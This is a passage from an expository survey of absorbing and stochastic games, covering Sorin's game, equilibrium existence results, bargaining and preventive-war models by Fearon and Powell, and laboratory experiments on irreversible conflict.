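where M is a large number chosen at the start. With M = 10, player 1 begins with a probability of 1/100. If player 2 has played Right in 15 of the first 20 rounds, the probability falls to 1/225, and if player 2 has done so in only 5 of them, it rises to 1/25. Player 2 can lower player 1's current payoff by playing Left, but leaning towards Left makes Top more likely just when it is likely to succeed. In long games this rule guarantees player 1 at least 1/2 − 1/M, and a larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2. No rule guarantees the full 1/2 in this uniform sense.

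### Sorin's game

In the Big Match, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Sorin kept player 1's payoffs and gave player 2 a separate set:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0* | 0, 2* |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 again wants to play Top when player 2 plays Left, and Bottom when player 2 plays Right. Player 2 wants the opposite. As long as player 1 plays Bottom, the two players' payoffs add up to 1 in each round. Once player 1 plays Top, the sum is fixed at either 1 or 2 from then on, depending on what player 2 played in that round.

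Player 1's minmax payoff is the value of the Big Match, 1/2. Player 2's is 2/3. By playing Left with probability 2/3, player 2 can expect 2/3 whether player 1 plays Top or Bottom. Both could do better than this. If player 1 played Top in the first round while player 2 played Left with probability 0.6, they would expect 0.6 and 0.8. More generally, if player 2 plays Left with probability a when player 1 plays Top, they expect

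(a, 2(1 − a)).

When a is strictly between 1/2 and 2/3, both players get more than their minmax payoffs. These outcomes are also efficient, since neither player could get more without the other getting less.

Sorin proved that none of them is an equilibrium payoff at any discount factor δ below 1. Every equilibrium gives the players exactly 1/2 and 2/3. Sorin's paper uses the discount rate λ = 1 − δ, which is the weight of the current round.

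The proof starts from the first round of the equilibrium that is best for player 2. Let w₂ be player 2's payoff in that equilibrium, s the probability of Top and t the probability of Left. If player 1 were certain to play Top, player 2 would play Right, and player 1 would then prefer Bottom, a contradiction. If player 2 were certain to play Left, player 1 would play Top, which leads to the same contradiction. If player 1 were certain to play Bottom, player 2 would still play Right some of the time, earning nothing in this round and at most w₂ on average afterwards. Player 2's payoff would then be at most δw₂, which is less than w₂, another contradiction. If player 2 were certain to play Right, player 1 would be certain to play Bottom, which has just been ruled out. So both players must randomise.

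Players only randomise between actions that give them the same payoff, so Left and Right must each be worth w₂ to player 2. After Bottom the game starts afresh, and player 2 can then expect at most w₂ again. Therefore

- from Left: w₂ ≤ (1 − s)(1 − δ + δw₂)
- from Right: w₂ ≤ 2s + (1 − s)δw₂

By the first inequality, 1 − s is at least w₂/(1 − δ + δw₂). By the second, it is at most (2 − w₂)/(2 − δw₂). Both can be true only if

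w₂(2 − δw₂) ≤ (2 − w₂)(1 − δ + δw₂),

which simplifies to 3(1 − δ)w₂ ≤ 2(1 − δ). The factor 1 − δ cancels, so w₂ is at most 2/3 however patient the players are. Since player 2 can secure 2/3 alone, every equilibrium gives player 2 exactly that.

A similar argument works for player 1. Let u be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff. Top gives player 1 the payoff t, so t = u. Bottom must also give u, so u ≤ (1 − t)(1 − δ) + δu. Substituting t = u and simplifying gives u ≤ 1 − u, so u is at most 1/2, which player 1 can also secure.

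In equilibrium, player 2 plays Left half the time and player 1 plays Top with probability (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). Player 1 waits 21 rounds on average at δ = 0.9, counting the round in which Top is played, and 201 rounds at δ = 0.99. Greater patience lengthens the wait without improving the payoffs. At every discount factor, the rounds before Top carry exactly two thirds of the total discounted weight on average, and the two players' payoffs in those rounds sum to 1 per round. Once Top is played, they sum to 1.5 per round on average. The players' combined equilibrium payoff is therefore 7/6, which equals the sum of their minmax payoffs.

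Fixing the number of rounds does not change the equilibrium payoffs. In a single round, the only equilibrium has player 1 play Top with probability 1/3 and player 2 play Left with probability 1/2, which gives them expected payoffs of 1/2 and 2/3, respectively. Now suppose that every equilibrium of the game with n − 1 rounds gives these averages. Player 2 is then indifferent in the first of n rounds only if player 1 plays Top with probability 1/(2n + 1), and the averages are again 1/2 and 2/3. By induction, every equilibrium gives these averages for any finite number of rounds.

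The strategies in these equilibria do not guarantee the players the payoffs they could secure. Player 2 could guarantee 2/3 by playing Left two thirds of the time, but has to play it half the time to keep player 1 indifferent. Player 2 would then average only 1/2 if player 1 kept playing Bottom.

### The same game without discounting

Sorin showed that if the players care only about their long-run averages, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the efficient outcomes (a, 2(1 − a)) with 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 2/3. This set does not include (1/2, 2/3), the only equilibrium payoff at every δ below 1.

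Inefficient outcomes cannot be equilibria in this game. If player 1 never plays Top, the players' long-run average payoffs add up to 1. But player 1 can guarantee 1/2 and player 2 can guarantee 2/3, which add up to more than 1, so at least one of them would gain by deviating. In any equilibrium, player 1 must therefore play Top eventually, and all outcomes after Top lie on the efficient line.

To reach a given point on that line, player 2 plays Left with probability a in every round. Player 1 uses a rule like the one for the Big Match, but compares how often player 2 plays Left with a instead of 1/2. If player 2 plays Left more often, to collect the payoff of 1 against Bottom before player 1 plays Top, then Top becomes more likely and will probably coincide with Left, which leaves player 2 with 0 forever. If player 2 plays Left rarely enough that player 1 never plays Top, player 2's average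 payoff is at most about a, which is no more than 2(1 − a) if a is at most 2/3. Player 1 has no reason to deviate, because Top yields a and Bottom yields only 1 − a.

This plan works only if player 1 loses nothing by waiting. At a = 0.6, player 1 expects 0.4 in each round of waiting and 0.6 in every round from Top onwards. With any discounting, player 1 would rather play Top immediately. Player 2 would foresee this and play Right, so the plan would fail.

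The two results differ partly because they define equilibrium differently. Sorin's definition for the undiscounted game allows a player to gain a little by deviating, as long as suitable plans can make that gain as small as desired. The efficient outcomes are uniform equilibrium payoffs in this sense, so they are also nearly stable when δ is below 1 but close to it. Very patient players could therefore achieve these outcomes if they ignored small gains. They might not ignore them, because a small average gain can add up to a large total. At δ = 0.9999, an average gain of 0.01 is worth as much as a single payoff of 100 now, while no payoff in this game exceeds 2 a round.

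### A failure without a seizure

In the two-state example, cooperation fails because A can take more than cooperation offers. Neither player can do that in Sorin's game. Player 2 has no move that ends the game, and player 1 can end it only by playing Top, which gives an expected payoff no greater than the probability that player 2 plays Left. The amounts that the two players can each secure add up to 7/6, while the efficient outcomes give them a total of between 4/3 and 3/2. The earlier test for very patient players compares what each can secure with the total available, and by that test there is more than enough to satisfy both.

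Absorption also makes a better outcome possible here, since both players can get more than their minmax payoffs only if player 1 eventually plays Top. But they cannot enforce how they reach that outcome. Suppose they agree on payoffs of 0.6 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, and player 1 plays Top in the first round as planned. Player 2 is supposed to play Left with probability 0.6, but can get 2 in every round by playing Right for certain. Player 1 cannot punish this afterwards, because the payoffs are already fixed for all later rounds.

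A different division does not solve the problem, because every value of a from 1/2 to 2/3 fails at every discount factor. The public coin that repaired Renault and Ziliotto's first example is not a simple remedy here either. If the players were supposed to play Top and Left after a given toss, player 2 would play Right anyway.

### Does a uniform equilibrium always exist?

Sorin's game has uniform equilibria, but nobody knows whether every absorbing game with four or more players does. At any fixed δ below 1, every absorbing game has an equilibrium in which each player uses the same probabilities in every round before absorption. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues credit the 1964 proofs of this to Fink and Takahashi.

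Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that two-player absorbing games have uniform equilibrium payoffs, and Vieille extended this to all two-player stochastic games in 2000. Solan proved in 1999 that three-player absorbing games also have uniform equilibrium payoffs. According to Solan and Vieille, nobody has yet extended the three-player result to stochastic games in general.

The class of games that Solan and Vieille settled in December 2025 allows any number of players. Everyone gets 0 until absorption and something positive afterwards. The other condition concerns which combinations of actions keep the game going. Imagine a safe that opens only if two people turn their keys in the same round:

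| | B waits | B turns key |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | game continues | game continues |
| **A turns key** | game continues | safe opens, game ends |

The three combinations that continue the game form an L, a rectangle with one corner missing. The theorem applies if no connected group of such combinations forms a full rectangle, where two combinations are neighbours if they differ in only one player's action. A game that any player can end alone does not qualify, because only one combination continues it and a single combination counts as a rectangle.

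The missing corner helps because the players can check on each other before the game ends. If each turns the key with probability 0.01 in every round, the safe opens after 10,000 rounds on average. By then each has turned the key about 100 times, enough for the other to notice a player who turns it too often or too rarely. The players can then punish the deviator before the safe opens. Solan and Vieille build the full equilibrium from blocks of rounds with such tests, and the others hold a player who fails a test to the minmax payoff from then on. They do not know how to extend the method to games in which some absorbing payoffs are negative or in which players earn something before absorption.

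As of November 2026, nobody had settled whether all finite stochastic games have uniform equilibrium payoffs, which Neyman called a foundational open problem in a paper dated July 2026. The answer is yes if a mediator can send each player private recommendations in every round. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) proved that approximate equilibria exist in a related class of three-player games, in which any player can end the game and the payoffs from doing so may vary randomly over time. For larger groups, their proof requires that what the players observe over time contains enough randomness, such as an endless series of coin tosses, to replace a public lottery. They do not know whether the result holds for more than three players without that randomness.

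## Conflicts whose winner keeps the advantage

Many formal models of war have the structure of an absorbing game. Two sides divide something each round, either can start a fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. Unlike the players in the Big Match, both sides lose something when they fight, so they have a reason to settle. Political scientists use these models to explain why the two sides sometimes fight anyway.

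### The bargaining model of war

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to war.

More generally, let the stakes be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B again be the two sides' costs of war. A prefers peace to war if its share is above p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c_B. The interval between these limits is called the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so whenever this sum is positive, some deals are better than war for both sides. A higher p moves the range up without shrinking it, so a stronger A should get a larger share, but the two sides still have no reason to fight.

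This result assumes that the sides can divide the stakes freely, that neither likes to gamble, and that they agree on p. If each were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would agree about their chances, so disagreement must come from private information. Leaders have reason to misrepresent this information because a state that seems stronger can get a better deal.

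Private information explains long wars poorly. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and after a few years of fighting each side should know the other's strength well. Private information also doesn't fit the outbreak of war in 1939. In the standard informational models, a government that knows what its opponent would accept always prefers to concede it, but Powell points out that Britain went to war after becoming more certain of what it was facing in Hitler.

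The other explanation is a commitment problem. Fearon's two players divide their $100 only once, but rivals who share a border or a state must divide something every year, and they cannot bind themselves this year to a division for next year.

### A rival that will soon be stronger

In Fearon's model of preventive war, A demands a share of a pie in each round, and B either accepts or fights. The pie is worth 1 a round, and the winner of a war gets all of it in every round from then on. The model uses four quantities:

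- p₁ is A's chance of winning a war in the first round.
- p₂ is A's chance in every later round, and is higher than p₁.
- c_B is B's total cost of war, which B bears once.
- δ is the discount factor of both sides.

From the second round on, A demands as much as B will accept without fighting, which is p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). The factor 1 − δ spreads the one-off cost of war over all later rounds. In the first round A is still weak and can offer B the whole pie, but no more than that. B therefore compares two average payoffs:

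- from fighting now: 1 − p₁ − c_B(1 − δ)
- from the best possible offer: (1 − δ) + δ[1 − p₂ − c_B(1 − δ)]

The first is larger, and B fights, if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and fighting a war reduces B's total payoff by one round's pie. At δ = 0.9, fighting now is worth 5 to B. Peace is worth at most 3.7, because B would get the whole pie once and 0.3 a round afterwards, so B fights. At δ = 0.7, fighting is worth 1 and peace is worth up to 1.23, so A can prevent the war by giving B about 77 per cent of the first pie. B fights if δ is above about 0.76.

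A higher δ raises the left side of the condition because B's weaker position in later rounds counts for more, and the one pie that A can hand over now counts for less. It lowers the right side because the one-off cost of war shrinks relative to an endless stream of pies. This cost shrinks with the square of 1 − δ because B cannot avoid it entirely by waiting. Once A is stronger, A demands more because war would hurt B, so B loses most of the same amount even in peacetime. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes p₂ > p₁, and even a tiny one-step rise in A's chance of winning leads to war.

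Fearon stresses that a declining state like B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. B does not have to expect an attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked them, it would be able to press harder in the Balkans, where its policy threatened Austria-Hungary's stability. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held them to it later.

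Fearon does not think this reasoning caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the reasoning made them more willing to risk war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave preventive motives a larger role and wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

### When no efficient equilibrium exists

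Powell generalised Fearon's argument in 2004 to stochastic games with two players. The earlier test of what the two sides can lock in is the special case of a fixed pie. The full version applies to any state k of the game and to total discounted payoffs instead of averages:

- M_i(k) and M_j(k) are the amounts that players i and j can each secure from state k onwards, or their minmax payoffs for the rest of the game.
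- E[M_i(next)] is the amount that i can expect to be able to secure from the next round onwards.
- T(k) is the most that the two players together can expect from state k onwards.
- a_i(k) is the least that i gets in the current round if play is efficient.

Player j will abandon efficient play at state k if

M_j(k) > T(k) − a_i(k) − δE[M_i(next)].

The right-hand side is the most that i can credibly leave to j, because i gets at least a_i(k) now and will not later accept less than it could then secure alone. By Powell's theorem, the game has no efficient equilibrium if every efficient course of play can reach a state where this inequality holds for one of the players.

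If no payoff is negative, a_i(k) is at least zero. Leaving it out gives a slightly more demanding condition that is easier to interpret:

δE[M_i(next)] − M_i(k) > T(k) − [M_i(k) + M_j(k)].

The left-hand side is the expected growth in i's power, meaning the amount i can secure alone. The right-hand side is the surplus from cooperation, which is what remains after each player receives the amount it could secure alone. Efficient cooperation is therefore impossible if power is about to shift by more than the surplus in a single round. This cannot happen in an ordinary repeated game. The right-hand side is never negative, and the left-hand side is never positive because the players can secure the same amounts in every round.

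Cooperation can also fail when the condition does not hold. Sorin's game, for example, has no efficient equilibrium at any δ below 1. In Fearon's model, war can occur when the condition is not met because the rising side makes every demand and keeps the whole surplus. If the declining side made the demands instead, it would keep the surplus and have more to lose from a war.

The type of cost matters too. Fearon's one-off cost hardly matters to very patient states, but patience does not shrink the permanent losses in Powell's 2006 version, where war destroys a fraction f of the pie. For a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, the two changes together have a large effect on the δ above which B fights:

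| What war costs | A, the rising side, makes the offers | B, the declining side, makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| One round's pie for each side, once | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| A tenth of the pie, permanently | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| A fifth of the pie, permanently | 0.76 | B never fights |

Powell's general condition also begins to hold at the values in the last column, since it allows B to get everything that A could not secure by fighting. With permanent losses and B making the offers, even an extremely patient B fights only if A's chance of winning rises by more than f/(1 − f). This threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the pie and 25 if it destroys a fifth. Fearon's conclusion that patient states fight over any shift, however small, therefore depends on how he models bargaining and the costs of war.

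### Coups, civil wars and laws that are hard to repeal

Powell's theorem covers several models that economists and political scientists had developed separately. In one of them, Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can overthrow it. The elite would lose too much from a coup in normal times, but it would lose less in a recession. During a recession the government can placate the elite by cutting taxes, but only to zero, and one round without taxes may not be enough. The government would have to promise low taxes for years. But normal times will probably return in the next round, and the government will then have no reason to keep its promise, so the elite stages a coup during the recession.

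Powell's theorem requires a large shift in what each side can secure, but the shift need not be permanent, since the country in this model can alternate between democracy and elite rule.

Fearon later applied similar reasoning to civil wars. His model has a government that is usually strong but occasionally weak, and rebels who can fight only when it is weak. To prevent a rebellion, the government would have to offer the rebels regional control for many rounds, but it will probably be strong again in the next round and take that control back. Each round of fighting can end in government victory, permanent secession or a stalemate, and after a stalemate either side can continue the war. The fighting can therefore last a long time even though neither side misjudges the other's strength.

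In de Figueiredo's model, two political parties fight over policy without using force. Both would benefit from leaving each other's policies in place. But a party that rarely holds office can seldom retaliate, so the stronger party risks little by overturning the weaker party's policies. When the weaker party does win office, it may therefore make its policies hard to repeal, even though this also makes them rigid and costly.

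Some evidence for this comes from American state politics. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they were politically weak. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected to lose control. Powell considers these studies the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism but doubts that much can be learned from them about places with weak institutions. In a legislature, power can shift quickly because a few seats can decide who holds it. It is less clear what would make power shift so quickly where no such rule determines who governs.

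### Bargaining over the sources of power

In the models so far, power shifts because of economic growth, recessions or elections. The bargain itself can also shift power, for instance when one side cedes a strategic mountain pass. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the gain to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

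Fearon showed in 1996 that such fears do not always lead to war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the side that wants more land can take it a little at a time. The other side is just willing to accept each demand, so the two never fight. They fight only if some piece of land changes the odds abruptly.

As before, the size of the jump needed to cause a war depends on whether the war's costs are permanent and on who makes the offers. Powell found that with one-off costs, a jump of any size can lead very patient states to fight. If war permanently destroys a fraction f of the pie and the side that must give way makes the offers, the jump must be at least f/(1 − f). Few rivers or ridges are likely to change the odds of winning a war by that much. If the side demanding land makes the offers, however, small jumps can still lead to war even when the losses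 are permanent.

Powell also considers a government that faces rivals at home, and whose leaders would be more likely to stay in office after winning a war than after settling peacefully. The opposition would be better off promising the leaders the same benefits without a war, but once in power it would have no reason to keep that promise. The leaders may then choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

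### Fighting in order to change the balance

In Fearon's preventive war model, A grows stronger whether or not anyone fights. In other models, the rivals' relative strength would stay the same in peacetime, but conflict changes it. In one of these, from Skaperdas and Syropoulos's *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, waste rises with the value that the rivals place on the future, their initial resources, the potential growth of those resources and the effectiveness of conflict.

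Putting more weight on the future can lead rivals to arm more. Suppose that two sides buy arms and that each side's chance of winning a prize equals its share of all the arms. If the prize is worth V, each side spends V/4 in equilibrium, so each spends 1.5 on a prize worth 6. If winning also brings an advantage worth 4 in the next round, and both sides discount that round by a factor δ, winning is worth 6 + 4δ and each side spends 1.5 + δ. At δ = 0.9, the two sides together spend 4.8, compared with 3 if they cared only about the present, and each still has an even chance of winning.

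McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, point out that Skaperdas and Syropoulos do not distinguish between buying arms and using them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) make this distinction in a model with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the rivals first arm and then either fight or divide the pie peacefully. A settlement avoids destruction, but it covers only the current round, and both sides must arm again for the next one. A victory gives the winner an advantage in later rounds, which matters more the more the rivals value the future. In the last round there is no later advantage to win, so the rivals have no reason to fight. A known last round thus favors peace, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it undermines cooperation.

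*Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes in the shadow* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2015) extends this approach to an endless game. Two groups contest a country's land, and the winner of a fight keeps all of it forever without buying any more arms. In a simplified version, two equal rivals split a pie of 6 each round, and each must spend 1 a round on arms to hold its half. Peace is therefore worth 2 a round to each. A fight destroys the whole pie in that round, so each gets −1. The winner then gets 6 in every later round and the loser gets nothing, so before the fight each side expects an average of 3 for each of those rounds. In the earlier notation, c = 2, d = −1 and w = 3, so peace can hold only if δ is at most 3/4.

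Above that value, both sides expect to do better from war than from armed peace, because war ends the spending on arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find cases in which open conflict is better for both groups than settlement. The rivals would do better still if they disarmed and shared what they are competing for, but they cannot enforce a lasting agreement to do so.

The two kinds of model therefore imply different remedies. Fearon's B fights to avoid a future decline and would do so even if arms cost nothing, so slowing A's rise would help. The equal rivals in the arms example expect no decline, but they would gain from enforceable limits on arms because they would spend less on arms during peace.

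Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. If attacking brings no military advantage, at least one of two very patient states prefers war when the permanent losses from fighting are smaller than their combined military spending. In the example, arms take up a third of the pie, so war is attractive unless it would permanently destroy at least that much. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

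### Slower shifts and larger payments

Power seldom shifts all at once, and when it shifts gradually the two sides can often avoid war by bargaining. Suppose that war permanently destroys a tenth of the pie and that δ is 0.9. If A's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.8, B fights no matter who makes the offers. If it rises by 0.05 a round for eight rounds, A can always offer B enough to prevent a war, because B loses less than one round's pie by waiting another round. Bargaining is less reliable when the rivals are more patient. At δ = 0.99, B again fights over a rise of 0.05 if A makes all the offers, but not if B does.

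Powell doubts that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to cause wars in this way, although he adds that it is hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. A state that is falling behind can also offset part of the loss by spending more on arms. Sudden shifts may be more plausible when a third party changes sides. Powell cites a study by Fearon and Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the war. Most of these changes did not appear to result from events in the war.

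A large enough payment could also prevent a war over a sudden shift. In the example of Fearon's model at δ = 0.9, B could get 5 from fighting and at most 3.7 from peace, so A's best offer fell short by 1.3. Suppose A could borrow that amount and pay it to B in the first round, on top of the whole pie. After repaying the loan, A would get a total of 5, compared with 3 from a war in which A also lost the equivalent of one round's pie. Powell mentions credit and foreign aid as possible solutions. But once A was stronger, the lender would need a way to make it repay, and B would need to be able to keep the money.

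A can also give up some of its future strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

### Peace and war in the same model

Even where fighting is an equilibrium, peace may be one too. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, open conflict is always an equilibrium because neither group can bring about a settlement alone. Under some conditions settlement is also an equilibrium, and the model then does not determine which will happen. Powell considers multiple equilibria a weak explanation of war unless a theory can explain why the players would choose the worse one. His condition avoids this problem because it rules out every efficient equilibrium. Fearon's preventive war model also avoids it because its equilibrium is unique.

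A settlement that is better for both sides can still fail if one of them could gain by secretly preparing for war. In the arms example, a side that expects its rival to spend 1 could spend 2, refuse to settle and win with probability 2/3. Its average payoff would be 6δ − 2, which is more than the 2 it gets from peace if δ is above 2/3. When δ is between 2/3 and 3/4, both sides prefer peace to an even fight, but each would attack if it could arm more heavily than the other expects.

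The rivals might try to prevent war with the kind of threats that support cooperation in ordinary repeated games. McBride and Skaperdas leave out such threats, which they consider fragile, and let behaviour depend only on the current state. This makes it easier to conclude that patience leads to war. However, Caro-Burnett and colleagues allow such threats and reach a similar result for countries that can eliminate a rival.

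Permanent victory is a strong assumption. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing theories of commitment problems do not adequately explain how wars end. If two states fight because neither can trust the other's promises, it is unclear why they would trust a peace treaty while both still exist. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that defeat cripples a group's capacity, organisation or will to fight again, and acknowledge that nothing else in their model would stop it from doing so. If the loser could recover, the winner would have to keep spending on arms, which could eliminate the gain that made fighting attractive.

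## Laboratory tests of irreversible conflict

In a laboratory, an experimenter can write a permanent victory into the rules and set the discount factor by telling subjects the chance that each game will continue. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a good way to measure how much political leaders value the future. Tingley notes that this difficulty left scholars of international relations with little systematic evidence on whether a longer future makes preventive war more likely.

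### Repetition without irreversible moves

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Subjects cooperated 9 per cent of the time in single-round games and 38 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4. A higher chance also makes games longer, so subjects might have cooperated more just because they played more rounds. Dal Bó therefore also ran games with a fixed number of rounds equal to the average length of the uncertain ones. Subjects cooperated less in the first round of the fixed-length games than in the first round of the uncertain ones, and in the known last round they cooperated about as little as in a single-round game.

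The payoffs mattered too. Dal Bó tested two versions of the dilemma at δ = 1/2. In the first, c = 75, d = 100 and w = 45, so cooperation is an equilibrium because δ only has to be at least 0.45. In the second, c = 65, d = 100 and w = 35, so it is not, because δ would have to be at least 0.54. Both players cooperated in almost 19 per cent of outcomes in the first version and less than 3 per cent in the second. Earlier experiments had given weaker or contradictory results, though in two of them subjects played against the experimenter instead of each other.

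### Fighting to end an armed peace

McBride and Skaperdas used the same continuation probabilities as Dal Bó for a game in which a single fight permanently decides who gets the prize. In their model, two rivals contest a prize worth Y in every round, and each must spend e on arms per round while both survive. A fight destroys an amount D of that round's prize. The winner gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

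For the two rivals together, fighting costs D now and saves 2e in each later round. No settlement can satisfy both of them if the saving is worth more than the damage, which happens when

δ > D/(D + 2e).

This condition does not depend on either side's chance of winning, because a stronger side demands a larger settlement. Credit could help in Fearon's model of preventive war, but it would not help here. The rivals would have less to share in peace than the winner gets after a war, so no payment between them could make up the difference.

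McBride and Skaperdas also let the rivals choose how much to spend on arms. A longer future then makes war more likely in another way, because victory is worth more and each side arms more heavily. Suppose Y = 100, D = 30, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. By their formula, each side spends 30 a round at δ = 1/3, 42.5 at δ = 0.5 and 92.5 at δ = 0.75. In the last case, the two sides together would spend far more than the prize is worth. The experiment excludes this effect by fixing the cost of arms at 30.

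The subjects were 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. The instructions mentioned only points, fees and a coin toss. In each match, two subjects chose between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each got 20 points a round (half of 100, minus a fee of 30). If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, and the loser got −30 and then 0. Subjects chose only once per match, before they knew how many rounds it would last.

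In the earlier notation, c = 20, d = 5 and w = 50, so flipping has the higher expected payoff once δ exceeds 1/3. The table shows the expected payoffs for the whole match and what subjects chose:

| Chance of another round | Both split | Anyone flips | Choices to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Subjects flipped much more often when the game could continue, but they flipped about as often at a 0.5 chance of continuation as at 0.75, even though the expected gain from flipping rose from 15 points to 75. The order of the matches may have affected this result. In the session where the chance of continuation only went up, the share of flips was 22 per cent at a chance of 0, 51 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 0.75. In the session where it only went down, the corresponding shares were 35, 59 and 57 per cent. There is therefore strong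 evidence that people fight more when the game may continue, but only weak evidence that they fight even more as continuation becomes more likely.

Either subject could impose the coin toss on both, so pairs ended up in conflict more often than individual subjects chose it. About half of the pairs ended up in conflict even when there was no later round and both would have done better to split. When the chance of a later round was 0.75, only 8 per cent of pairs settled.

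Of the 72 subjects, 39 flipped more often at both of the higher chances of continuation than at zero, as McBride and Skaperdas had predicted. Another eight flipped more often at one of them and no less often at the other, bringing the total to 47, or 65 per cent. Five never flipped, three always did, and four flipped most often when the chance of continuation was zero.

Threats play no part in this result. In a game of exactly two rounds, splitting would be worth 40 and flipping 55, just as they are at δ = 0.5, so a known end would change nothing here. Dal Bó's subjects, by contrast, needed an uncertain end to keep retaliation possible. Because subjects in this experiment made one choice per match, they could neither retaliate nor reconcile. Their choices showed that people will gamble on a permanent prize when it is large enough, but they had no opportunity to keep the peace in the way the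 folk theorem describes.

The 2009 working paper and the 2014 journal article report the same 72 subjects and the same results, so they count as one test. In the working paper, McBride and Skaperdas applied the model to lawsuits as well as wars, arguing that a court ruling can secure an owner's rights for years, while paying off one claimant may attract others. The article leaves out the lawsuit model and limits its conclusion to "a particular conflict setting". It also mentions two later experiments that build on the design, one in which the damage depends on how heavily the sides arm and one about litigation.

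### Rejecting offers from a rising rival

The rivals in that experiment are equally strong until one wins. Tingley instead tested Fearon's model of preventive war, with 36 subjects at δ = 0.3 and 36 at δ = 0.7. In each round, player A offered the other player a share of a pie worth 1. If the other player rejected the offer, the two fought, which cost each side 0.2. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round.

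In theory, B should reject any first offer when the discount factor δ is 0.7, because fighting is worth 2.13 and peace at most 1.56. At δ = 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, and A can match that by offering 0.73 of the first pie, so B should not reject A's first offer.

Each subject played once against everyone else in the session, and then the whole series was repeated. These are the shares of first offers that B rejected:

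| Size of the first offer | δ = 0.3, first series | δ = 0.7, first series | δ = 0.3, repetition | δ = 0.7, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| 0.5 or more | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 or more | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the discount factor made no difference to how often B rejected in the first series. In the repetition, B rejected 12 percentage points more often at δ = 0.7, which is weak evidence by the usual standards (one-sided p = 0.08). The gap is wider and statistically clearer among offers of at least half the pie, but that comparison is less reliable because subjects chose the offers themselves and offered more at δ = 0.7. Since generous offers should make rejection less likely, the 12-point gap may understate how much a longer future increased B's willingness to fight.

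The rejection rates of 51 and 63 per cent are far from the predicted 0 and 100. At δ = 0.3, this is partly because A offered too little, 0.56 on average in the first series and 0.63 in the repetition, so B was often right to reject. Even an offer of 0.7 is slightly too low, since accepting it is worth 0.77 to B and fighting is worth 0.8. B's acceptance of 39 per cent of the offers of 0.7 or more at δ = 0.7 is harder to explain, because even the whole pie would not have been enough. One possible reason is that fighting carried a 30 per cent chance of leaving B with nothing, and a cautious subject might accept a lower expected payoff to avoid that risk.

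Tingley's statistical tests account for repeated decisions by the same subject. However, all 12 subjects in a session played against each other, so behaviour could spread through the group, and only three separate groups played under each discount factor.

### Varying the shift, the cost and the promises

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, ran a larger experiment with 470 students at Nanjing Audit University. They kept the discount factor fixed and varied the other factors that should matter. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made the offers, and only the declining player could start a fight, so neither player could start one out of fear of being attacked. A fight was for all 20 tokens and ended the game. In the basic version, a fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning was 0.8 in the first stage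 and 0.3 in the second.

Once the declining player is weak, the rising player has no reason to offer anything more. The most that the rising player can credibly offer is therefore the 10 tokens of the first stage, and the declining player should fight at once if fighting is worth more than that. In the basic version it is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11. The other versions changed one feature each:

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Games with a fight in the first stage |
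|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | war | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning 0.7 instead of 0.8 | 9 | peace | 41.0% |
| Cost of fighting 9 instead of 5 | 7 | peace | 26.8% |
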